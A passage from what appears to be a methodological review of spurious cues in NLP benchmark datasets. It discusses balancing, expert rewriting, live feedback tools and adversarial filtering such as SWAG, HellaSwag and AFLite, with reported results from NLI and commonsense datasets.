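Deletion can do more damage than the table shows if it goes too far. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a team removed all contradictions containing "no" from SNLI, the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed items. If "no" appeared in 80 contradictions, 10 neutral items and 10 entailed items, deleting all 80 contradictions would let a model that sees "no" rule out contradiction with certainty. To balance the labels, the team would have to stop after deleting 70 contradictions, which would leave 10 items of each kind.

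Something similar happened in a dataset about company finances. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write hypotheses and then applied z-filtering, a method from *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022). Z-filtering builds a cleaned dataset in batches. Before each batch, it recalculates z for every feature, then rejects any new item containing a feature among those most strongly linked to the item's label.

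Before filtering, "might" was linked to the neutral label with a z of 56.75. Afterwards its z was 25.82, which Magomere and colleagues describe as a reduction. But in their list of remaining cues, "might" is linked to contradiction, so it had become a cue for a different label. A likely reason is that the filter rejected neutral hypotheses with "might" because they often also contained other listed words, such as "influenced" or "factors".

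Even when the label stays the same, a lower z after filtering doesn't prove that the skew is smaller. Because z grows with the square root of the number of items, deleting three quarters of a dataset at random would halve every z and leave the average skew unchanged. A team comparing a draft with its revision should therefore report the shares too.

### When edits remove artefacts

Gardner and colleagues also worked out when small edits produce a dataset without skewed words. In their model, an editor picks items at random, changes each a little and labels the result. For a given word, s is the share of edited items containing it whose label has changed, and e is the share in which the editor added the word. If the word's original share with its usual label was 1 / (2 − r), its share in the edited items is

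[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r)

This equals one half in only three cases. The first is r = 0, which means the word was never skewed. The second is e = 1, which means every edited item with the word lacked it before the edit. That can hardly be true of all words at once. The third is s = 1/2, so the practical advice is to change the label in about half of the edits, whichever words an item contains.

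In the numerical example, an editor who follows this advice picks 50 of the 100 items at random. About 35 of them change from False to True and 15 from True to False, which leaves about 50 of each. This takes 30 more edits than the linguists needed when they knew about the cue. However, applying the same procedure to the whole dataset balances every word the editors leave in place, including words nobody has noticed. "Year" would stay at 40 True and 40 False on average.

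Linguists in a model-driven review edit the items that a known cue has drawn to their attention, and they change them all in the same direction. This takes little effort but fixes only that cue.

The formula also explains a result about data in which every edit changes the label. If s is 1 and the editors don't add the word, a share of 70% becomes 30%, so the edited items alone contain the opposite cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to revise texts to fit a different label without making unnecessary changes. Models trained on the originals failed on the revisions, and models trained on the revisions failed on the originals. Models trained on both did well on both, as one would expect, since any word kept in the revision occurs equally often with each label in the combined data.

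Gardner and colleagues checked their condition on two datasets that Gardner and a partly different team had edited in 2020. For the typical word in the edited BoolQ questions, the label had changed about 43% of the time. Many words in the original questions leaned towards "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were detectably skewed. In a set of film reviews, the label had always changed, and the edited texts were as skewed as the originals. These results fit the theory, but the BoolQ comparison may exaggerate the improvement. The test assumed that half of the answers would be "yes", but about 62% of answers in BoolQ as a whole are "yes", so even an uninformative word would lean that way in the original questions.

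The derivation also assumes that the words, the edits and the label changes are independent. Gardner and colleagues admit that people can't achieve this. An editor might make true statements false by inserting "not" and make false ones true by correcting a date. Half the labels would change, as recommended, but "not" would now be a cue for False. They treat the result as a guideline and recommend that teams monitor the rate of label changes and the words in the edited data.

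### Whether balancing can go far enough

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is too weak and balancing everything is too strong. Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still label all four phrases correctly by memorising the word pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

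Balancing pairs of words as well would close this gap, but then "very good" would have to appear in negative texts as often as in positive ones, and nobody could learn its meaning from the data. If a team balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no information about the label would remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

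This proves that no dataset can be free of all links between text and label, since the label has to follow from something in the text. But it does not justify leaving a skew like that of the numbers in place. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some cues and can help models generalise to new data.

They also object that some of these links are knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who isn't told otherwise should assume so. A model trained on data in which recipients are unhappy half the time would not learn this default. The objection is strong for commonsense tasks such as COPA, where the right answer is often just what usually happens. It is weaker for KB-BoolQ, in which the paragraph must settle every answer. It also applies more to training data than to test data, because balancing a test can't remove what a model has learned elsewhere.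 Schwartz and Stanovsky propose relying less on large training sets and giving models only a few examples, which would offer fewer cues to learn.

Serrano and colleagues tested whether large-scale balancing works in practice. They weighted the training items in SNLI to balance 3,866 words at once. The average gap between a label's share for a word and its overall share fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but for 200 randomly chosen word pairs the gap rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. RoBERTa models trained on the weighted data were still clearly more accurate on test items whose label was the usual one for their words.

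The word "nobody" illustrates why the rise for word pairs occurs. Balancing it by weight alone would require counting each of its 13 exceptions about 364 times as much as one of the 2,368 contradictions. Any pair of words in those 13 items would then become a strong cue. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. Their results are less discouraging for rewriting by hand, because linguists can write many new exceptions with different wording, while weights only amplify the few that exist. Results also differed on QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences that may answer them. After the weighting, the RoBERTa models no longer showed a detectable difference, although a smaller model trained from scratch did.

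### Whether single words should be independent of the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the standard. He considers simple reviews with three parts, such as "the pizza / was / delicious", and finds three ways a word can become linked to sentiment. Reviewers may like pizza more than sushi. They may use "wasn't" more often in negative reviews. And "delicious" will be linked to positive reviews unless reviewers negate their adjectives exactly half the time.

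Only the link between "pizza" and sentiment is clearly spurious, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. "Delicious" would be linked to positive sentiment even if no writer were biased. If one in ten reviews containing "delicious" says "wasn't delicious", the other nine are positive because of what the word means. Every word would be uninformative only if all of these frequencies balanced perfectly, which Eisenstein expects to be extremely rare in real language.

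A word can also affect the meaning without predicting the label. If reviewers negated half of their adjectives, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" would predict the label, yet changing either would still reverse the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that a skewed word is only a candidate for removal. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether changing the word should change the answer, and cleaning should focus on skewed words that shouldn't affect it.

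Gardner and colleagues' argument about "amazing" partly answers this. They want to know whether a model can combine words, and a test doesn't show that if "delicious" alone is enough to answer nine items out of ten, however natural the link is. Eisenstein's rule would also leave some obvious artefacts in place. Removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the label, so the rule wouldn't flag the word for cleaning. Yet according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is linked to contradiction in data from crowd workers but not in text written under more natural conditions.

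In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He resolve part of the disagreement by separating two kinds of cue. A film director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient for labelling "The differential will not grow" correctly, so a good model has to use it together with the rest of the item. Numbers in yes/no questions are the same kind of cue as "not", because changing one can change the answer.

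Joshi and colleagues then tested what balancing does for each kind of cue. They added two exclamation marks to some MultiNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant cue, and used the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise as a necessary one. For each cue, they split the items into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same on both groups for the exclamation marks. For word overlap, a model trained only on high-overlap items did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in training.

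The two groups differ in more than overlap, since low-overlap entailments often require world knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. So the experiment shows that a model needs enough varied examples of the less common kind as well as balanced data, not that balancing failed to remove the cue. Reviewers can therefore remove an irrelevant cue, but they should keep a necessary one such as "not", balanced across labels and in many different sentences.

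### Cues made of several words

All of these tests can miss a cue that depends on a combination of words. Counting single words would not flag the four phrases about good and bad things, and counting pairs within a sentence would miss cues that connect the two sentences of an NLI item. Wu and colleagues extended the z-test to neighbouring word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model, but someone has to think of each such feature before the test can check it.

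Testing every possible combination of words quickly becomes impractical. SNLI's 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, the required z would rise only from about 5.0 for single words to 6.6 for pairs. But with two equally common labels, even a pair that always appears with the same label would have to occur in at least 44 items to reach that threshold, and most pairs are much rarer.

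Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search for combinations without listing them first. Without using the labels, their program learns a grammar that treats each hypothesis as its premise with words replaced, added or deleted. It then ranks these edits by how much they reveal about the label. In a sample of 65,000 SNLI items, one group of replacements, such as "man" with "woman" or "dog" with "cat", occurred in 1,235 items, and 91.1% of these were contradictions. For another group, which includes replacing "standing" with "sitting", 92.6% of items were contradictions. When the hypothesis added an adjective that the premise lacked, such as "tall" or "sad", 72.1% of items were neutral.

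A hypothesis-only model can't detect a replacement, because it never sees the word that the writer replaced. But it is debatable whether these patterns are artefacts. If a caption describes a man standing, a hypothesis that he is sitting contradicts it, and a model that notices this has compared the two sentences as the task requires. The pattern becomes a shortcut when a model applies it without reading the rest of the sentence, for example when the photo shows both a man and a woman. Deleting the contradictions would remove sound inferences from the dataset. Adding items in which the same replacement does not produce a contradiction would keep those inferences and make the label depend on the rest of the sentence.

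## Experiments on the people who write and revise items

Gardner and colleagues' formula describes an idealised editor. Only experiments can show how real writers react to new instructions, live feedback or a model that responds to what they write. The main experiments all use NLI data.

### Linguists who changed the instructions between rounds

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) came closest to a controlled trial of expert review in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and used a writing test to form three groups of similar skill. In the end, 37 people worked in a baseline group and 30 in a group whose instructions linguists kept updating. Another 32 received the same updates and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. Assignment was close to random, except that three people who didn't want to chat went to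 the other groups.

The groups worked in parallel for five one-week rounds. They wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, taken from the online magazine *Slate*. Each group produced about 3,500 items per round and 17,500 in total. In every round, four other workers from the same group relabelled 500 of the items, and the majority label counted as correct.

Between rounds, five linguists studied the data much as a team would in a model-driven review. They trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, ranked words by PMI, tested models on sets that expose known shortcuts, and read the items. They then changed the instructions for the next round to ban certain words for each label. By the fifth round, a contradiction could not contain "never", "no", "not" or "always", among others. They also offered 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no nouns,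 verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the premise. Workers attempted 29% of these challenges in the group without the chatroom and 21% in the group with it.

The cues became weaker but didn't disappear. In all three groups, the hypothesis-only model became more accurate as the training data grew, but it improved less in the two groups with linguists (p = 0.049). The average PMI between words and labels rose in the baseline group and fell in the other two (p = 0.022). Parrish and colleagues also trained a simple model whose only input was the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. It did better than always guessing the most common label, by 9.5 points on the baseline data, 8.1 on the linguists' group's data and 6.9 on the chat group's.

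Comparing the growth of the cues is sensible, because all groups had the same instructions in the first round and any initial difference cancels out. However, each method had only one group of workers. The team estimated uncertainty by retraining RoBERTa ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data, with the data grouped by writer. This shows how much the result depends on particular writers in the group, but not what a different thirty people would have written, so a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

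The ban on words could create the opposite cue, just as deleting every contradiction with "no" from SNLI would make "no" a sign that the label is not contradiction. In this study the ban probably helped, because first-round contradictions with "never" could balance later items in which the word appeared with other labels. A team that banned the word from the start would not have those contradictions.

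### Harder items, but no better training data

Models scored about 5 points lower on the relabelled items from the linguists' groups than on those from the baseline group. Parrish and colleagues take this as a sign that the test data is harder, and think wrong labels are unlikely to explain it because other workers had checked these items. But the checkers confirmed the writer's label less often in the groups with linguists (89.8% without the chatroom and 91.4% with it) than in the baseline group (93.7%). Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from items that are unclear to people too.

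The new data did little to improve the models trained on them. These models did better on two parts of HANS, in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, but the difference was statistically significant only for a RoBERTa model that had already been trained on MultiNLI. Models trained on the three groups' data were about equally accurate on MultiNLI items from other kinds of text and on a set written to fool models.

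That result is less discouraging for benchmark teams than it sounds. MultiNLI has many of the same cues as the baseline data, so a model that learns them in training can use them again on the MultiNLI test. Removing cues from the training data might therefore improve a model's reasoning without raising its MultiNLI score. The outside tests also measured how useful the items were for training, while a benchmark team mainly wants to know how well the items work as a test.

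The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data. Only about half of the workers in the chat group used it, and the number of active workers fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. The chatroom also nearly doubled the linguists' workload. With the linguists' time valued at $40 an hour, an item cost about 38 cents in the baseline group, 50 cents with linguists and 60 cents with linguists and chat.

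### Live feedback from a quality score

A writer in that study might have to wait a week to learn that a habit was causing problems. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) presents VAIDA, a tool that gives feedback on each item while the writer is still working on it.

VAIDA relies on a data quality index with seven parts:

- the new vocabulary an item contributes
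- the repetition of words and phrases across items
- the similarity of its sentences to others in the dataset
- the similarity of the words within the item
- the similarity of the hypothesis to the premise
- the frequency of words and phrases with each label
- the similarity of training items to test items

The writer sees a green, yellow or red circle for each part and can revise the item before submitting it. A function called AutoFix finds the word in the hypothesis that most influences a model's prediction and suggests a replacement. An analyst then accepts or rejects the item, or passes it to TextFooler, a program that swaps words until a model gets the item wrong.

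Arunkumar and colleagues tested the tool with 23 writers and 8 analysts, who were software developers, testing managers and students. Each writer worked without help, with the circles, with AutoFix and with the full system, in random order. The team kept 69 items from each condition and another 69 that analysts had put through TextFooler. It reports that artefact levels in the items fell by 45.8% overall and by 71.7% with TextFooler.

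The paper doesn't explain how it calculated these percentages. It equates a high index score with few artefacts, so the figures apparently come from the index itself. If so, the writers could see the measure of success and revise their items until it improved. A fall in artefacts on this measure shows that people can follow the feedback, but not that a model would find fewer cues in what they wrote.

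Only one of the seven parts directly compares labels, so an item's score can improve while its cues remain. In one example, AutoFix changed "The cat is not catching a treat" to "the cat is not getting a treat", and the score for similarity to the premise rose from 2.75 to 3.69. The revision kept "cat" and "not", although the audit of SNLI had found that cats and negation are associated with contradiction.

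BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 all did worse on the items written with VAIDA. The largest drops, 31.3% for BERT and 15.0% for GPT-3, were on the TextFooler items, which is unsurprising because TextFooler is designed to fool models. BERT's performance also fell by 20.7% when writers had only the coloured circles, which is better evidence that the feedback made items harder. But the paper reports no independent check of the labels, and some of the suggested wording is odd, such as AutoFix's change from a woman "preparing to sleep on a treadmill" to one "organizing to rest on a treadmill".

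A hypothesis-only model would have been a more independent measure. Sixty-nine items are far too few to train one, but the writers followed SNLI's instructions, so the team could have trained one on SNLI and compared its accuracy on items written with and without feedback.

The study is more informative about what helps people revise. With the circles alone, writers reported 60% more effort than without help. With AutoFix alone, they reported 89% more frustration, and some said they didn't trust suggestions whose effect they couldn't see. The full system, which showed both the problem and the effect of each change, reduced frustration by 44%. Reviewers in a model-driven review may also need to see whether a revision has worked.

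### Editing a sentence instead of writing one

Another approach is to change the task so that writers have fewer opportunities to leave cues. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, collected 8,500 training items with each of five methods. The baseline copied MultiNLI, giving writers a premise and three empty boxes. The second method used a whole paragraph as the premise. The third filled each box with a copy of the premise for the writer to edit, and the fourth filled each box with a similar sentence from Wikipedia instead.

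The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent on each method's own validation items. The third column of figures is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the premise, calculated as for SWAG. The last column is the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that includes COPA and BoolQ, for a model trained first on the NLI data.

| Method | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Share remaining | SuperGLUE |
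|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes (baseline) | 57.9 | 84.8 | 48 | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3 | 78.3 | 33 | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4 | 82.9 | 14 | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.5 | 24 | 70.3 |

Editing the premise removed most of what a hypothesis-only model can exploit, while accuracy with both sentences barely changed. This is probably because the three hypotheses then share most of their wording, so words are less likely to occur with only one label. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions. In the data from edited premises, the word most strongly associated with a label was "years", and only 135 of its 239 occurrences were in neutral hypotheses. The data from the two editing methods also showed no clear link between the label and the number of words the hypothesis shared with the premise.

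In the fifth method, writers saw two similar premises and wrote a sentence that was true of only the first, then one that was false of only the first. This produced no neutral items, so chance accuracy was about 50%. The hypothesis-only model scored 56.9%, compared with 62.4% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size with the neutral items removed.

Part of the improvement may come from practice. The team ran the five methods one after another with overlapping groups of writers and regularly gave feedback that discouraged repeated patterns. Bowman and colleagues note that writers had received more of this feedback by the time they began the later tasks, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Practice seems unlikely to explain the whole 17-point difference between the baseline and edited premises.

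Bowman and colleagues nevertheless describe their main result as negative, because they wanted data that prepare models for other tasks, and all four new methods did worse than the baseline at this with both RoBERTa and XLNet. They suggest that giving writers an empty text box encourages a kind of creativity that is useful in training, and that artefacts are a tolerable side effect. They also write that the new methods may be helpful for evaluation data, which is what a benchmark needs.

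### Labelling without writing

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) removed the writing altogether. A program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with a machine translation of its counterpart in another language. Workers only chose the label. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many items.

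The usual negative words were no longer the strongest cues for contradiction, but other cues appeared, as apparently happened with KB-WiC's dictionary sentences. In the pairs of similar Wikipedia sentences, the words most associated with contradiction were "census", "population" and "2010", perhaps because sentences about two different towns often match except for their figures. Shared words also became a much stronger cue for entailment. In the news data, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words in entailments and about 22% in other items. When people wrote the hypotheses, these figures were 24% and 18%.

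Hypothesis-only scores were lower for the automatic pairs than for the written items, but Vania and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since their datasets were small and the automatic pairs may have been of poorer quality. Workers agreed less on the labels for the automatic pairs. After training on them, RoBERTa also scored 3.7 to 5.3 points lower on other tasks, on average, than it did with no NLI training.

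### Writers who try to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers write items with immediate feedback from a model. A worker receives a short passage and a label, writes a hypothesis to fit, and sees the probability that the model gives each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model is wrong, two other people check the item, and a third decides if they disagree.

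After each round, the team trains a stronger model on the new items and older data, and the next round's writers have to fool that model. The first round used BERT, and the next two used groups of RoBERTa models so that writers couldn't exploit a single model's weaknesses. The three rounds produced about 17,000, 45,000 and 100,000 training items. The training sets include items that the model got right, but the test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and people confirmed.

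Nie and colleagues measured the remaining cues by training RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on each round's test set, where chance is 33%. The last two rows are for a model trained on the combined data from SNLI, MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | hypothesis | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
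| Adversarial NLI | hypothesis | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| All | hypothesis | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| All | both sentences | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The first row shows that cues learned from older datasets are useless here. In the second round, they even seem to point slightly towards wrong answers, as expected when writers look for sentences that mislead a model trained on those datasets. The second row shows that the writers left new cues. Nie and colleagues describe such scores as slightly above chance, but in the first round they are almost 18 points above it. The scores fall in later rounds, probably in part because each new model had learned the previous round's cues, so writers had to avoid them.

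In the second and third rounds, seeing the premise adds less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are very difficult, not that they are full of artefacts. The comparison is unfair to RoBERTa, because these items entered the test after RoBERTa models had failed on them. Still, because the gain is so small, a score of 45% on the third round is very weak evidence of whether a model can use the premise.

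Later audits found similar cues. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI together, and it scored 53.2% on the Adversarial NLI validation items, compared with 61.5% when given both sentences. When the hypothesis-only model was trained on just 8,500 items, most of them from the two older datasets, it scored 34.3%, which is close to chance. A chance-level score on a small draft may therefore not mean that its items are clean.

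Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues also point out in *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) that hypothesis-only accuracy on Adversarial NLI is well above chance. When they deleted all pronouns from its test items, RoBERTa lost 4.2 points on the first round and nothing on the other two. This result is weak evidence of artefacts, because many inferences don't depend on a pronoun and a model that scores below 50% has few points to lose.

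The remaining cues reflect a difference between attacking a model and reviewing a dataset. The writer sees one item and one model's answer to it, and succeeds as soon as the answer is wrong, so it makes sense to reuse a trick that works. Nie and colleagues found that 38% of a sample of first-round items involved reasoning about numbers or quantities. If writers used such a trick more often for one label than for the others, it would become a new cue. A reviewer who compares thousands of items can notice such an imbalance, as KoBEST's linguists did with numbers, but may overlook a weakness that an inventive writer would find in minutes.

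### A direct test of expert rewriting

No expert in these experiments rewrote items by hand to remove a known cue. The linguists working with Parrish and colleagues changed only the instructions for new items, and VAIDA's analysts used a program that swapped words for them. The linguists' results make it plausible that experts who study a dataset between rounds can identify cues worth acting on. The results for edited premises suggest that revising a sentence can leave fewer cues than writing a new one. But those writers edited the same text for all three labels, whereas a reviewer correcting a cue usually changes items in one direction. In the pilots for WANLI, workers' revisions often brought back known artefacts, so the benefit may not carry over to such reviewers.

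A direct test would start with three copies of one draft dataset. Experts would revise the first after seeing which cues an ad-hoc model had found. Other experts would spend the same number of hours revising the second just by reading it, and the third would stay unchanged. The team would then train a new partial-input model on each version and have outsiders check the labels. Comparing the first two versions would show what the model adds to the review, and comparing the last two would show what careful reading achieves on its own. None of the studies above made this comparison. Parrish and colleagues can't separate the two effects because their linguists used both models and their own reading, while the baseline group had neither.

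Such a test would need about 1,500 test items per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in partial-input accuracy from 60% to 55%. None of KoBEST's test sets has that many. Rotating the data, as the CTKFacts team did, would provide enough predictions without new items.

Weaker cues would still not prove that the scores had become more valid. To check that, the team would have to run the same full-input models on all three versions and see which version's scores best predict the models' performance on items that other people wrote, using a different method, to test the same ability.

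## Experiments that remove or replace items automatically

A benchmark team can also automate revision through adversarial filtering. SEA-NLI, for example, used GPT-5.2 to rewrite the pairs that were easy for two models. Because it takes little effort to run a program on the same data many times, researchers have compared filtering with removing the same number of items at random, a control that the studies of human revision lack.

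### SWAG: replacing wrong endings until a classifier fails

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at the piano. The right ending, taken from the video's next caption, is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

For each context, a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings. The program assigned nine of them to the context and then repeated four steps:

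1. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the smaller part, find the generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one.
4. Replace up to two of these per context with unused candidates that the classifier rates higher.

Each round splits the data differently, so every context eventually loses the wrong endings that are easiest to detect. The classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. The substantial drop came only after the other three models were added to the one that used length and predictability.

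SWAG had very few artefacts by one measure. The fastText classifier, which had scored 67.0% on SNLI from hypotheses alone, scored 29.0% on SWAG, where chance is 25%. But a stronger network that saw only the endings scored about 43%, while the best model at the time scored 59.2% with the whole item. The endings alone were therefore enough to reach about half of the best model's margin over chance. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, because they had filtered only for style.

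### BERT's success and the rebuild as HellaSwag

BERT appeared later in 2018 and came close to the human score of 88% on SWAG, although it could reach most of its accuracy from the endings alone. In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues investigated why by shuffling the words within each ending, which lowered BERT's accuracy by less than 10 points. When they also hid the context, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had achieved on complete items. BERT had apparently learned which words are typical of machine-written endings.

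They then ran the filter again with BERT-Large as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%. On endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it has, so if they all share a flaw, every replacement will have it too. The same could happen in a manual review if annotators rewrite the flagged items with their usual formulas.

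HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It also added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a detectable mistake. After filtering, BERT still scored about 35% on endings of one sentence, 40% on two and 50% on three. The team chose two-sentence endings.

After filtering, BERT's accuracy on the video captions was 25.5%, but people chose the right ending only 60% of the time, so many of the "wrong" endings must have been reasonable. Over several rounds, workers identified endings that seemed realistic and the team replaced them. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's also rose, so part of the difficulty the filter had created came from bad items. Later audits still found many faulty items in HellaSwag.

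On the finished dataset, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. To see how much the choice of filter mattered, Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the WikiHow part using BERT-Base, a model about a third of the size, as the filter. BERT-Large scored 63% on that version, compared with about 41% on the version filtered with BERT-Large.

Screening removed the artefacts in SWAG that style classifiers could detect, but left others that BERT could exploit. A claim that a dataset has no artefacts, such as the one about KoBEST, is therefore hard to judge without knowing which model the team used to look for them.

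### AFLite: removing whole items

SWAG's method needs a large supply of wrong answers, which an NLI dataset doesn't have. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes items instead. Its inventors used it to build a commonsense dataset called WinoGrande, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it more widely. On SNLI it works as follows:

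1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, and set that tenth aside.
2. Use this model to turn every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 50,000 random items and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random items.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
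5. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, as long as these are at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining items, and stop when fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75.

If an item is outside the training sample in 58 of the 64 runs and the classifiers label it correctly in 50 of those, its score is 50/58, or 0.86, so it is a candidate for removal. AFLite needs much less compute than SWAG's method with BERT because the large model runs only once and each round retrains only the small classifiers.

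Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with a known artefact. The points lay in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, but 75% of them had an extra feature that indicated the correct answer. Using this feature, a linear classifier scored between 74% and 84% on four versions of the data. After AFLite filtered the data, the linear classifier scored between 51% and 53%, close to chance. A more flexible classifier that could learn the circles lost only 6 to 13 points.

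Real items are harder to interpret because RoBERTa, like SEA-NLI's DeBERTa filter, sees both sentences and may label an item correctly without any cue.

### Filtered data compared with random subsets

AFLite reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues also drew 92,000 items at random to check whether a smaller training set alone would lower scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

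| | Original | Random subset | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The dataset's smaller size explains about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. But the comparison doesn't show that the removed items contained artefacts, because deleting the items a model gets right will lower its score even on a flawless dataset.

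The share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the premise is more informative. If AFLite had mainly removed items with cues in the hypothesis, this share should have fallen sharply. It fell from 65% to 52% in SNLI and from 47% to 34% in MultiNLI, but rose from 32% to 34% in QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences. AFLite seems to have removed items with such cues only somewhat more often than other easy items in SNLI and MultiNLI, and no more often in QNLI. However, these shares are calculated as if all labels were equally common, and the filtered SNLI has many more neutral items than contradictions. Always answering "neutral" would therefore be right more than a third of the time, so the true share for SNLI may be lower than 52%.

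Le Bras and colleagues also removed the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the filtered data, almost 10 points more than after AFLite, and the researchers concluded that repeated filtering is necessary. Repeated filtering clearly makes the data harder for RoBERTa, but it may not remove more artefacts. A hypothesis-only score for the single-pass version could have helped to show whether it does.

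Better evidence comes from models trained on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items and tested on other benchmarks. On HANS items where the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on filtered data, 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set. The filtered data also gave the best results on two other kinds of misleading overlap. Part of this advantage may come from the extra neutral items, because "neutral" counts as a correct answer in all of these tests. That explanation is less plausible for Adversarial NLI, where starting from filtered data raised accuracy by 0.8 to 6.6 points across the three rounds. However, the random subset did best on items that require world knowledge.

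### WinoGrande and PIQA

In a WinoGrande question, the model fills a blank with one of two things mentioned in the sentence, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large." Writers produced the questions in pairs, so that changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. As in Balanced COPA, each candidate is therefore the right answer to exactly one question in the pair.

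The makers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 validated questions and ran AFLite on the rest, which left 12,282. In some of the removed questions, the right answer and the words near the blank were both positive or both negative. A list of skewed words would miss this pattern because it doesn't depend on any single word. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the final test, and people scored 94.0%. However, AFLite filters questions individually, and about a third of the remaining questions had lost their partner, which partly undid the safeguard people had built in by pairing questions.

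Each PIQA question gives two ways to do something practical, and the model must choose the better one. For example, to find a small object lost on a carpet, it is better to cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a hair net than with a solid seal. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020), in *PIQA*, filtered the questions using AFLite with embeddings from BERT-Large. BERT then scored 66.8% on the test, below GPT (69.2%) and RoBERTa (77.1%), although it beat GPT on most other benchmarks. Bisk and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the filtering. But they also found BERT's training unstable, and BERT-Large was the best model on HellaSwag even though it had been used to filter that dataset.

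### Unknown patterns and named cues

Two comparisons of AFLite with methods that target particular cues had opposite results. WinoGrande compared AFLite with random removal and with a filter based on the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words and answers, measuring the distance between the embeddings of questions with different answers. That distance was 2.53 before any removal, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after the PMI filter and 0.12 after AFLite.

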